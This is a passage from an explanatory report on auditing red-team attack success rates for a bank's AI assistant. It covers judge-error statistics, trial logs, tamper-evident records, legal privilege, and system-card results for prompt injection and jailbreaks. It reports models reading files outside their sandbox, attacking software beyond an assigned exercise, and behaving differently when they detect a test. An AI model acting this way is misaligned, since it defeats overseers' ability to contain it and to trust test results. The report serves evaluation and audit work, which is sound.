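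Many of the prompts, such as "Can you assist in building an AI system for political lobbying?", asked whether the model could do something but didn't ask it to do so. A model that answers yes hasn't built anything. If a bank tester asks "Can you change a phone number without checking who I am?" and the assistant wrongly says yes, it has misinformed a customer but hasn't changed the number. Before the test, the bank should compare every prompt with its written policy and remove any whose answer would break no rule.

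### Putting the judge's errors into the interval

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the correction for judge errors to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. To apply the correction, the bank has to estimate the TPR and FPR from a sample of human-labelled responses, and those estimates are uncertain too.

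Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the confidence interval. If p̂ is the observed rate in n responses, and people have labelled m₁ real successes and m₀ real failures, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + (1 − α)² FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α² TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ) / (TPR − FPR)

If the bank's judge correctly flags 45 of 50 known successes and wrongly flags 4 of 400 known failures, the interval for the true attack success rate is 0.5% to 4.0%, using the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues recommend. With a perfect judge, it would be 2.1% to 4.3%. If the judge were tested on only 100 known failures and wrongly flagged one, the adjusted interval would be 0% to 4.6%. Both adjusted intervals assume independent responses, so clustering would widen them.

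*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the pass mark instead. A judge with these error rates would report a rate of 5.45% for a system whose true rate is exactly 5%. After the pass mark is lowered to allow for uncertainty in the test and in the judge's error rates, the bank would pass with up to 39 flagged responses. The researchers warn that their approximations may be less accurate for rare failures and that the method doesn't handle disputed human labels.

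They also derive a condition for when a judge is worth using. When successes are rare, a judge has to be very accurate to meet it. The bank's judge narrowly fails at a true success rate of 2.2% and a limit of 5%, so human labels on a random sample of responses would provide a slightly stronger test alone than combined with any number of the judge's verdicts.

A judge's error rates can differ between the models it evaluates, so rates measured on one model may not be valid for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on two language models that answered biology questions. With the same judge, the difference between the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR), which is the denominator in the correction, was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. In one comparison, applying shared error rates to both models led to a confident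 conclusion that the better model was worse.

Fiedler's simulations favoured a method called PPI++, which starts from human labels for each model's own responses:

α̂ = human rate in the sample + λ (judge's rate in the whole test − judge's rate in the sample)

The multiplier λ depends on how useful the judge is. If people find successful attacks in 2% of a random sample, and the judge flags 2.7% of that sample and 3% of the whole test, the estimated success rate with λ = 1 is 2.3%.

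### What an auditor would need

An auditor would need a written success criterion, dated before the test and detailed enough to settle cases such as the invented balance. The auditor would also need a sample of responses labelled by people who hadn't seen the judge's verdicts, and a record of how often those people disagreed. Wan and colleagues also recommend reporting the judge's prompt, model version and cutoff.

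With only 1,000 responses, the bank's staff could read them all. In a larger test, they could read every flagged response and a random sample of the rest. Suppose they confirm 20 of the 30 flagged responses, then read a random 300 of the other 970 and find no successes. By the rule of three, at most about 1% of the unflagged responses are successes, so the judge probably missed no more than ten, and the real count is probably between 20 and about 30. This check uses the assistant's own responses, so the bank doesn't have to rely on error rates measured on another system.

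Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and attack method. The bank would therefore report it separately for the assistant with and without its new filter. If the filter replaces disclosures with an apology and the judge is a keyword rule, the judge may start to miss leaks that come with an apology. The count could then fall from 30 to 12 partly because the judge misses a larger share of the successful attacks.

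## Records that let another party check the test

An auditor has to read the responses to find out whether the bank's judge missed leaks that came with an apology, and can do so only if the bank kept them. Resolving most other doubts about the 3% also depends on what the bank recorded at the time.

### The record of one trial

The table shows what the bank might record for one of its 1,000 trials.

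| Field | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and attempt | Goal 47 (a stranger's balance), attempt 3 of 5 | Nobody can tell repeats from separate goals or allow for clustering |
| Time | 14 September 2026, 10:42:07 UTC | Nobody can match a change in the results to an update |
| Model version | Dated model name and the supplier's fingerprint | The result may describe a model that customers no longer use |
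| System prompt | Full text of revision 31 | A later edit to the instructions goes unnoticed |
| Tools and data | Account lookup and identity check on, test database of 1 September | A refusal may only mean that the assistant couldn't look up balances |
| Sampling settings | Supplier's default temperature | The rate may describe settings that customers never encounter |
| Seed | Supplier offers none | A reader can't tell a missing seed from an unrecorded one |
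| Full input | Every message the tester sent | Nobody can replay the attack or check that it seeks something forbidden |
| Full output | The reply and every tool call | No second judge can review the verdict |
| Judge version | Model, instructions and cutoff | A change of judge looks like a change in the assistant |
| Judge's verdict | Success | Nobody can measure how often the judge is wrong |
| Human override | Reviewer B: failure, the balance was invented | Readers can't tell whose count the 30 is |

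Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that the model, the prompt and the data can all change while the host program's code stays the same. A version number for the bank's own software would therefore not cover them.

The recorded output has to include tool calls because the reply alone can be misleading. For example, the assistant might change a customer's phone number and then tell the attacker that it can't do that. A judge who saw only the reply would count it as a refusal.

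A human reviewer's decision should go next to the judge's verdict, not replace it. If the bank overwrites the verdict, it can no longer calculate the judge's error rates, and an analyst who later corrects the total for judge error would be correcting some mistakes twice. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper on live systems, argues more broadly that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough to trace failures in how people and AI systems share work, such as unclear roles or poor oversight. In the bank's test, a bare "override: yes" would not show whether reviewer B had read the response closely. The record should give the reviewer's reason and note whether they had already seen the judge's verdict.

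### What trial records make it possible to recompute

Suppose the bank's 30 successes came from ten goals, with three successes in five attempts at each. With the trial records, an auditor can count by goal and find that attacks succeeded at least once on 5% of goals. The auditor can also count by round. Suppose the five rounds of attempts produced 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 successes, in that order. Every attempt started a new conversation, so the rounds should have similar success rates, and chance would produce a trend this steep less than once in a thousand tests. The supplier may have updated the model between rounds, or the assistant may be carrying information over from earlier conversations. Either way, the overall 3% is an average of rates that rose from 1% in the first round to 5% in the last.

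An auditor can also give the stored responses to a second judge. If that judge labels only 18 of the 30 successes as successes and adds 6 from the other 970 responses, the rate falls from 3% to 2.4%. The total falls by only six, but the two judges' labels differ on 18 responses (12 removed and 6 added), which a person can then read.

A summary lets another party check much less. If the bank had recorded only that 10 of 200 goals succeeded, the number of successful responses could be anything from 10 to 50, a one-shot rate of 1% to 5%. A count of successes for each goal would give the exact rate, but it would not show the trend across rounds or include the responses a second judge would need to read.

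### The record of the whole campaign

Even a flawless set of 1,000 trial records can mislead if the bank ran the test four times and kept only the best run. The auditor therefore also needs a record of the whole campaign, starting with a plan the bank wrote before the first trial. Kaur wants testers to register four things before anyone decides on deployment: the categories of harm, the rates they aim to detect, how they choose prompts and the criteria for the decision.

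The bank's plan would list the 200 goals, the five attempts at each, the judge, the settings and the pass mark, which has to include the method of calculation. The bank's 3% result meets its 5% limit if every response counts as an independent trial, but not if each goal counts only once. A bank that chose the method after seeing the results could therefore pick the one that let it pass.

A test plan can set the goals, the time each tester gets and the point at which they stop, but it can't list every message, because human testers adapt their attacks as they go. Testers can log each departure from the plan with a date and a reason. If a campaign counts as one trial, the record also needs the messages in order and any notes the testers shared.

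The log should document exclusions as carefully as successes, listing every excluded attempt, the reason, and whether the person who excluded it already knew the result. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 attempts ended in an error message. If the bank drops them, the success rate is 30 out of 950, or 3.2%. If it counts them as failed attacks, the rate is 3.0%. If all 50 attacks actually succeeded despite the error message, the rate is 8%. The errors also may not be random, since the account lookup might time out more often when the assistant searches for somebody else's record.

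The record should also include pilot runs, abandoned runs and the reason for stopping. A reader can conclude little from the final run without knowing how many runs came before it, as the earlier calculation about restarting until a clean run showed.

### Formats for logs and reports

Inspect, an open-source testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), writes much of the trial record automatically. An Inspect log contains the task, the model, the generation settings and each sample with its input and output. The default log format is compact but needs software to read. UK AISI's *Log Files* describes a plain-text alternative that takes up much more space. An auditor can convert either format to text with the commands in UK AISI's *inspect log*.

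Each log also has a status of "started", "success" or "error". "Success" means only that the test run finished, whether or not the attacks worked. A log still marked "started" long after the test may come from a run that someone abandoned. The auditor should therefore ask for the whole log directory, although the bank could have deleted files from it.

Inspect can score a stored log again with a second judge, but opening another party's log carries a small security risk. According to UK AISI's changelog, the scoring command no longer imports a file that a log names as its scorer. With an older version, an auditor could have unintentionally run code that the tested company supplied.

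OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does while it runs, has conventions for generative AI that standardize the field names for each model call. It has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, which helps when a supplier's model name is an alias for whatever version is current. It also has fields for temperature, seed and token counts. Recording the text of prompts and replies is optional because the text may be sensitive, so the bank would have to switch this on before the test. The bank would also have to add its own fields for the attack goal and the attempt number.

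*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers the other end of the process, when results reach the public. It combines data about models, tests and reported scores into one record with four signals: whether the settings needed for a rerun are included, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether the score is comparable with other reports. Each score also has an address with up to five levels. For the bank, a reader could use this to see whether "3%" covers the whole test or only the goals about balances, and which scoring rule produced it.

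They applied the cards to about 102,000 published results. Of 50,461 combinations of model, test and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one of the few settings that Reuel and colleagues consider the minimum needed for a rerun. Temperature was missing from 93.9%. None of the 635 tests in the collection was linked to a plan registered in advance.

A card with no warnings is still weak evidence. The rerun signal doesn't account for seeds or hardware, and the comparison signal flags scores that differ by more than a fixed 5%, without allowing for chance. Reuel and colleagues also leave pilot runs and changes made during a test to separate registration systems, so an auditor would have to check those systems for most of the campaign record.

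The tester fills in Kaur's template for a clean result once for each model and category of harm. It records the trial unit, the number of trials and successes, the responses per prompt and the correlation between them. It also gives two upper bounds, one exact and one that allows for clustering. Further rows cover the test's power to detect a difference, the attack method's success rates on faulty and acceptable systems, how closely the prompts resemble real use, and the strongest claim the numbers support. If the failure may be too rare for any feasible test to rule out, Kaur wants the tester to say so and name the other evidence.

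Kaur accepts an upper limit on the correlation in place of an estimate, and after a clean run the bank could enter only a limit. The template has no rows for the judge, the model version or the sampling settings, so it is a good summary only for a reader who can also get the log.

| Format | Unit | Main contents | What the bank would have to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect log | One sample in a test run | Input, output, settings, scores | The plan, deleted runs, versions of its own prompt and filter |
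| OpenTelemetry conventions | One model or tool call | Models requested and used, settings, optional text | Goals, attempt numbers, the plan |
| Evaluation Cards | One reported score | Source, settings, documentation, comparisons | Every trial, most of the campaign record |
| Kaur's template | One category of harm in one model | Counts, bounds, strength of the evidence | Every trial, the judge, versions, settings |

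Reuel and colleagues compare their cards with 15 earlier formats and tools. Three frameworks from 2025, Audit Cards, Eval Factsheets and STREAM, set out what a report should contain. Every Eval Ever (2026) is a shared format for results, down to individual test items, with a converter for Inspect logs. They also cite PREP-Eval (2025), a protocol for registering a test in advance and reporting it. They judge that each existing format covers only part of the evaluation process and that most are still proposals without software to fill them in. For now, the bank would do best to keep Inspect-style logs with a dated plan and use a template only for the summary.

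### Logs of a system in operation

The best-known rules on AI logging cover systems in use, and a company can follow them without keeping any evidence of a red-team test. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, these logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is on the market. The article sets minimum log contents, such as the times of each use and the people who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification.

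Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Financial institutions keep them with the documents financial services law requires. Both articles apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The bank's assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, though one that assessed customers' creditworthiness would be.

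The European Commission's *Annex IV*, another part of the Act, lists the technical documentation for a high-risk system, including test logs and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people.

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard in preparation, sets out how to log events in AI systems. A draft went to a vote in November 2025, and *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the text had reached its final draft. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives the number ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still labels the European version a final draft. A companion European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, covers logging under the AI Act and, according to the German engineering association VDE, refers to ISO/IEC 24970. It is further behind, having gone out for comment in May 2026, with publication forecast for May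 2027. Companies that follow a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally listed for the Act, are presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard so far, on quality management.

The November draft, available as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), allows for logging during testing and mentions that testers have their own reasons to log. But it mainly requires organisations to choose which events to log according to risk. An operator might record every attack it detects and leave out uneventful conversations. That is sensible for a live system with millions of users, but the resulting log can't be used to calculate an attack success rate, because the denominator must include every refusal. The operator also has no reason to record the attacker's goal, and may not label an attack that looked like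 an ordinary question.

The bank can still use its operating logs to support the test. If they contain the same 1,000 requests at the same times, the auditor has good evidence that the testers attacked the live assistant and not a copy with stricter settings.

### Proof that nobody altered the record

CEN-CENELEC's draft describes integrity checking as making sure that log data is accurate, complete and free from tampering. Cryptography is much better at showing that data is free from tampering than at showing that it is accurate or complete.

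The simplest tool is the hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The bank can hash each trial record together with the previous record's hash. If someone later changes the verdict in trial 612 from success to failure, the hashes for that trial and the 388 after it no longer match. But the bank holds the whole chain and could recalculate the hashes, so the chain protects the auditor only if someone outside the bank already has a copy of the last hash.

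A trusted timestamp proves that a record existed by a certain time. The bank sends the record's hash to an independent service, which adds the date and time and signs the result without seeing the text. The timestamp doesn't prove that the record was new, so it can't show that a test plan was written before the attacks were run. The bank could have run the attacks in August, written a plan to suit the results, and had the plan timestamped in September before the official start of the test.

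A digital signature ties the record to whoever holds a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signed text is unchanged. If the bank's head of testing signs the log, they can't easily disown it later, but a false log can still have a valid signature.

Attested hardware goes further by letting an outsider check that a particular test program was running and, with a suitable set-up, that it produced a particular log. A special processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The bank can't attest a model it reaches over the internet, so the supplier would have to run the model on such hardware and share the attestations.

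An auditor needs evidence from outside the log to check that the log is complete, and the supplier's bill is easy to get. If the bank's log contains 1,000 requests and the supplier charged for 4,000 on the testing account, the auditor should ask about the other 3,000. Some may be retries or calls to the judge, but they may also be three earlier runs. The supplier's dates would also show the August attacks.

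None of this makes the test sound. Suppose the bank's 200 prompts all ask politely for a stranger's balance, the identity check is stricter on the test system than on the live one, and the judge looks for the words "I'm sorry". If the bank hashed, timestamped and signed every record and ran the whole test on attested hardware, the auditor could verify what happened, but the test would still be worthless.

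### Working attacks and private data

A full log also contains attacks that work. Someone who obtained the bank's successful prompts could use them on its customers, and Zhou notes that some attacks carry over from one model to another, so other banks might be at risk too. Publishing the log also spoils the test for future use, since developers can train their models to refuse the exact prompts. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep some test prompts private and control access to them.

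If the bank withheld everything, readers couldn't check its claims, so it should give different readers different parts of the record. The bank could publish the plan, the settings, the judge's instructions and the number of attempts and successes for every goal. The auditor could read the full log on a computer that the bank controls. The supplier needs the successful prompts to fix the model. If the bank also publishes a hash of every prompt and response, it can release the text after a fix, and anyone can check that it is unchanged. The bank should add a secret random string to short texts, such as an account balance, before hashing them, or an outsider could hash every plausible balance until one matched.

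Zhou warns that logs can hold sensitive prompts and outputs for longer than the rules allow, and a successful attack on a real account puts a customer's balance in the log. Redaction protects the customer, but a judge who sees "[balance removed]" can't tell whether the figure was real or invented. Planting fictitious customers, as suggested earlier for checking leaks, avoids most of the problem because the bank can show the auditor the complete response.

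### Legal privilege

Lawyers may give the bank the opposite advice from auditors, because a careful record of failures can be used in a lawsuit to show that the bank knew about a flaw. In American law, attorney-client privilege can keep some records out of court. It protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke say they think the privilege would probably cover a red-team test that lawyers direct for that purpose. They wrote while President Biden's executive order on AI was in force, and no court had ruled on the question.

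Most courts look at a communication's main purpose to decide whether it is privileged. Copying in a lawyer does not make routine product testing privileged. After a data breach, the retailer Target ran one investigation for business purposes and another under outside lawyers, and the separation allowed it to keep the second privileged. Eichen and colleagues recommend the same split for red teaming, with different teams and, if the company hires outside testers, different firms.

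Giving a report to an outsider, including a regulator, may waive privilege for that report and for related documents, particularly if the company discloses only the favourable parts. Eichen and colleagues therefore consider it safest to disclose nothing, or as little as possible and only in general terms. A report handled this way is useless as audit evidence. The bank has to decide before the test whether the results are meant to be privileged or to serve as audit evidence. A test meant for an auditor should be an ordinary business test that the bank expects to disclose.

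The split is risky for the auditor because the lawyers' test may have found much more than the one the auditor sees. But privilege does not cover the underlying facts. Eichen and colleagues point out that opposing lawyers can question employees about a system's behaviour even if the employees learned of it from a privileged report. An auditor can't compel answers in the same way, but can ask the bank's staff whether they know of any other way to get a stranger's balance. If they refuse to answer, the auditor can treat the refusal as a gap in the evidence.

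## What developers, outside testers and certifiers have reported

The bank did not build the language model behind its assistant, so the auditor will probably also receive the supplier's system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. System cards usually include red-team results, and the bank may hope to use these in place of some of its own testing. Until recently, most system cards contained little that an auditor could use.

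In a preliminary review, Kaur examined nine such documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result across the nine included exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. No result included the information on clustering needed to interpret it.

Exact counts can still leave the important rate unknown. The Claude 2 card discussed earlier counted the prompts that drew a harmful response, 4 of 328, but not the harmful responses. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. Kaur found one more clue in the card, which says that about half the responses to one of the flagged prompts were harmful. Anthropic could have removed the uncertainty by reporting the total number of harmful responses.

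### What a current system card contains

Developers now publish more, including Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September. The two are one model with different safeguards. Most of the attacks on AI agents in the card are prompt injections, which are planted instructions like those CAISI used in its hijacking tests. The table gives the results without Anthropic's specific safeguards against prompt injection.

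| Test | Size | Attacker | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious coding requests | 61 prompts, 10 runs each | Fixed prompts | 9.7% | Not given |
| Injection benchmark | 37 scenarios, 1,804 attacks | Attacks from public contests | 0.1% | Not given |
| Injection in coding, older attacker | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Program trained on the same scenarios | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
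| Injection in coding, newer attacker | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | The same program, trained for longer | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Injection in computer use | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Program optimised on the same scenarios | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Injection in a browser | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Attacks developed against an older Claude model | 2.64% | 10 of 110 |

Gray Swan, a security firm that organises public red-teaming contests, ran the benchmark and supplied the attacking program. The browser test is the only injection test for which Anthropic explains how it identified a successful attack. It used an automatic check inside each test environment.

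This is far better than the Claude 2 card. A reader can see what counts as a trial in most rows, and four of the rows show how widely the successes were spread. But none of the six results has a confidence interval, which can make a difference between models hard to interpret. Mythos 5.1 refused the malicious coding requests 90.3% of the time, and an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, refused them 83.6% of the time. If all 610 responses from each model were independent, the gap would be statistically significant. If each prompt always got the same answer, the repeats would add no information, and a simple comparison based on 61 responses per model could not rule out chance. Results for each prompt would show which case is closer.

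Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic does print margins of error, but they have the same fault as the textbook formula when failure rates are near zero. On 300 harmful requests about elections, Mythos 5.1 gave a harmless response 99.67% of the time, "± 0.66%", so the range extends past 100%. Models that scored 100% have no margin. Assuming one response per prompt, the Wilson interval would be 98.1% to 99.9% for the first score and 98.7% to 100% for a perfect one, so the two ranges largely overlap.

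### Five successes behind a headline

Anthropic reports that on Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% of the time against Opus 5. The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

The text below the chart reports five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. At that rate, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 1.0% of the time, so the chart's 1.0% seems to rest on those five successes. A 95% interval for 15 attempts would run from about 0.4% to 2.4%, and wider if the successes came from the same few scenarios. The upper end is still well below 4.8%, so the improvement over Opus 5 is probably real. An auditor can work this out only because Anthropic published the counts, which it did to make a different point.

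Comparisons with other companies' models are weaker. The Claude models ran without their injection-specific safeguards, while Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested the others through their public services, which may include extra protection. This difference would tend to favour Anthropic's competitors. Gray Swan also chose attacks that had already worked on several models, so the rates describe unusually effective attacks rather than average ones.

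A model's result can also change when the benchmark changes. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the original Opus 5 card listed a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The September card lists 4.8% for the same model. Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results between the two cards, which may explain the increase. A bank would underestimate the improvement if it compared the old Opus 5 figure with the new Fable 5.1 figure, and might think Opus 5 had become less safe if it compared the two Opus 5 figures.

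The news article's headline came from the original card's report of zero successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of similar ones, the upper bound on the share of scenarios where attacks succeed would be 2.3%. In the September card, browser attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 7 of 110 scenarios without safeguards and in none with Anthropic's strongest safeguards, so "solved" could at most describe the product with those safeguards.

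Precise percentages can also come from a small number of scenarios. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported from the February card for Claude Opus 4.6 that attackers had broken into a computer-use system by the 200th attempt 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, the number of computer-use scenarios in the September card. If the earlier test also had 14, the safeguards' apparent benefit amounted to three scenarios, and the intervals would be about 52% to 92% without safeguards and 33% to 79% with them.

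### Which model answered

The attack success rate for Fable 5.1 in coding mostly measures an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When one of Anthropic's filters detects a request about a risky subject such as hacking, it passes the request to Opus 4.8. In the test with the older attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Fable 5.1 answered 369 itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. In the test with the newer attacker, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826, and again none succeeded.

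Anthropic was right to include the older model's answers, because customers receive them. But the 9.26% would not apply to a bank's system if it used the model with different filters or a different fallback. The bank also could not treat the clean record on 2,826 requests as Fable 5.1's rate on all attacks, because the filter determined which requests the model saw and may have removed the most dangerous ones.

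The choice of attacker also reversed a ranking. With the older attacking program, attacks succeeded 2.68% of the time against Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1. With the newer one, they succeeded 90.93% of the time against Opus 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1. Both tests had 8,000 attempts per model, and more attempts with the older program would only have made a misleading result more precise. Anthropic calls the newer test a stress test and considers it harsher than real conditions, because the program trains on the same scenarios it then attacks. That is a fair point about risk in the field, but the reversal is still a reason not to rely on one attacker when comparing how robust models are.

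The card also corrects an error in earlier ones. Some Claude models can be run with or without "thinking", a stage of reasoning before the answer. Gray Swan found that its own tests labelled "without thinking" had used it, because a default setting had changed and the test program had not set the option explicitly. Both conditions in the earlier cards therefore used thinking, so comparing them did not show its effect. A log of the settings each run actually used would have made the mistake easier to find.

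OpenAI's cards use some of the same categories. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has separate sections for static jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks and prompt injection. The first two need separate rates because a trial is a fixed prompt in one and a conversation in the other.

### Results without a pass mark

A rate can justify releasing a model or holding it back only when somebody compares it with a limit. In one of the September tests, Anthropic had a limit but declined to apply it. The test measured whether a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training could run a covert political influence campaign on simulated social media. Anthropic ran each of two scenarios eight times at each difficulty level and reported median scores at the hardest level of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, within the range it associates with its higher risk tier.

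Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive. The scores were close to the maximum, so the test could no longer distinguish between levels of ability near the threshold, and other Claude models had played the human targets. Both are good reasons for doubt, but Anthropic knew before the test that the targets would be simulated and could have stated then what a high score would mean. If the bank measured 6% against its limit of 5% and only then decided that its test was too artificial to count, an auditor would object, even if the bank was right about the test.

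Mowshowitz (2026) raises a similar problem with the biology tests in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the card for the next version. Mowshowitz agrees that the model stayed below Anthropic's higher threshold for biological risk but asks what result would have put it above. Without an answer, readers can't check the conclusion.

Anyone relying on a pass mark also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) discusses a figure from the same card. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2's behaviour, a judge concluded from the model's internal activity that it had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a choice it made. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how much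 the behaviour changed, or in which direction. The audit did not measure attack success, but the same problem could affect tests that do. If a model refuses more often when it detects a test, the measured attack success rate will be too low, and extra trials won't correct it.

### What outside testers add

Outsiders found several of the problems that companies have disclosed this year. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its own alignment tests, caught recent cases of models acting beyond their limits. In one case, a partner saw Fable 5.1 read files outside the closed environment it was supposed to stay in. The partner investigated and found that the previous version had used the same flaw.

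An outside tester can do more with access to several versions of a model. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, tested several versions of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the versions shared the same underlying model but had different safeguards. One had its outer biological filters turned off, another had no biological safeguards, and others had all the safeguards that customers would get.

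With the outer filters off, an early version of OpenAI's model rarely refused requests in SecureBio's test on evading screening. The fully protected versions refused them every time, so testing only the finished product would have missed this weakness, which an attacker who got past the filters could have exploited. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test.

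The bank could do the same with its identity check and filters, but it should be more cautious about the retest. A developer who knows which requests failed can fix how the system handles them without fixing the wider fault, so a retest with no failures is stronger evidence if it includes requests the developer has not seen. SecureBio's schedule was also tight. It received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later, got updated versions on 6 November and finished on 13 November, four days before the release. An auditor would want to know whether the released version was the one SecureBio tested last.

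*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside its assigned cybersecurity exercise more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. AISI turned off the model's cyber filters, so the finding measures what the model attempted, not what a customer's installation would allow. Another language model simulated the surroundings, which kept the test from harming anyone but meant that chance in either model could affect the results. An auditor therefore needs repeated runs of each scenario before attributing a difference in rates to the model under test.

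Outside testing does not guarantee complete reporting, because the developer usually decides what goes into its card. As an unusual check on its own reporting in the September card, Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, access to many internal discussions and a near-final draft of the alignment section, and published the resulting review. According to the review, the draft was accurate, but its choice of what to include was open to question. Anthropic's staff had grouped the file-reading incident with two similar observations, but the draft reported only that incident individually and covered the other two in aggregate. The draft also left out one borderline audit result and some known gaps in the tests, including thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviours.

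None of that amounted to a material misrepresentation, according to the review. The reviewer was a model that Anthropic had built and prompted, so it wasn't an independent auditor, and Anthropic had asked for a summary fit to publish. Still, the check used the right kind of evidence, because a reader of the finished card could not have found those omissions, even by recalculating its percentages.

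### Grades and certificates

Most customers will not recalculate results themselves, and several schemes offer them a simpler answer. In December 2024 MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the jailbreak benchmark described earlier, launched AILuminate, which grades chat models on 12 categories of hazard. It had 24,000 prompts, half of them public for practice and half hidden for the official test. There were five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent". Most grades compared a model's rate of unsafe responses with that of a reference system built from small open models. "Good" meant roughly as safe as the reference, and "Excellent" required an unsafe rate below 0.1%.

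There are enough hidden prompts to make that top grade meaningful for a model as a whole, since 0.1% of 12,000 responses is 12. Single categories are harder to judge. If the prompts are spread evenly, each category has 1,000, and one unsafe response puts the model at the limit. A model with a true rate of 0.2%, twice the limit, would have a 14% chance of producing no unsafe responses in a category. Hiding the prompts also prevents outsiders from checking whether each one was fair. Some MLCommons members build the models it grades, so they have both the expertise to design the test and an interest in its results.

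AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that appeared in 2025, covers much more than red teaming. A company seeking a certificate has to meet public requirements on subjects such as data protection, security and accountability, and outside testers have to attack its agent at least once a quarter. A certificate shows that the company met these requirements, but not how many attacks were attempted or how many succeeded. The firm behind the standard, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also arranges insurance for AI agents, which gives it a reason to care about real failures, but it also has a reason to want companies to pass because that helps the standard grow.

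Suppliers can release new models less than a quarter apart. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, 75 days later. Anthropic took 69 days to get from Fable 5.1 to the version in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If the bank switched to each new model on its release day, it could adopt and replace a version between two quarterly tests. A certificate for the bank's assistant would be more useful if it named the model version and required a new test after every change.

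In 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and the government's media and technology regulator ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The pilot tested whole applications in their working context, which is closer to what the bank needs than a grade for the underlying model. Each pair chose what to test, so there was no common pass mark or certificate, and the published results were case studies. The pilot was partly meant to develop a market for AI testing, and the testing firms had an interest in showing that their services worked.

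The organisations in that pilot volunteered, as did every developer that published its attack counts. A bank that disliked its assistant's test results and told nobody would not appear in these sources, so they can't be used to estimate how often assistants fail or how well most companies test them. They are better evidence of what is practical. If the bank tells its auditor that more than five attempts per goal would be unreasonable, the auditor can point to tests with 200 attempts in each scenario, but can't claim that the bank's competitors do the same.

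## How auditors decide whether a variable result is enough

The bank's auditor now has 30 successes in 1,000 responses, along with the log behind them, and must decide whether they support the bank's claim that fewer than 5% of attacks succeed. Financial auditors and testing laboratories have made similar decisions for decades. Financial auditors draw conclusions about all payments from a sample, and laboratories use imprecise measurements to decide whether a product meets a limit. Their standards don't bind chatbot auditors, but much of the reasoning still applies.

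### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

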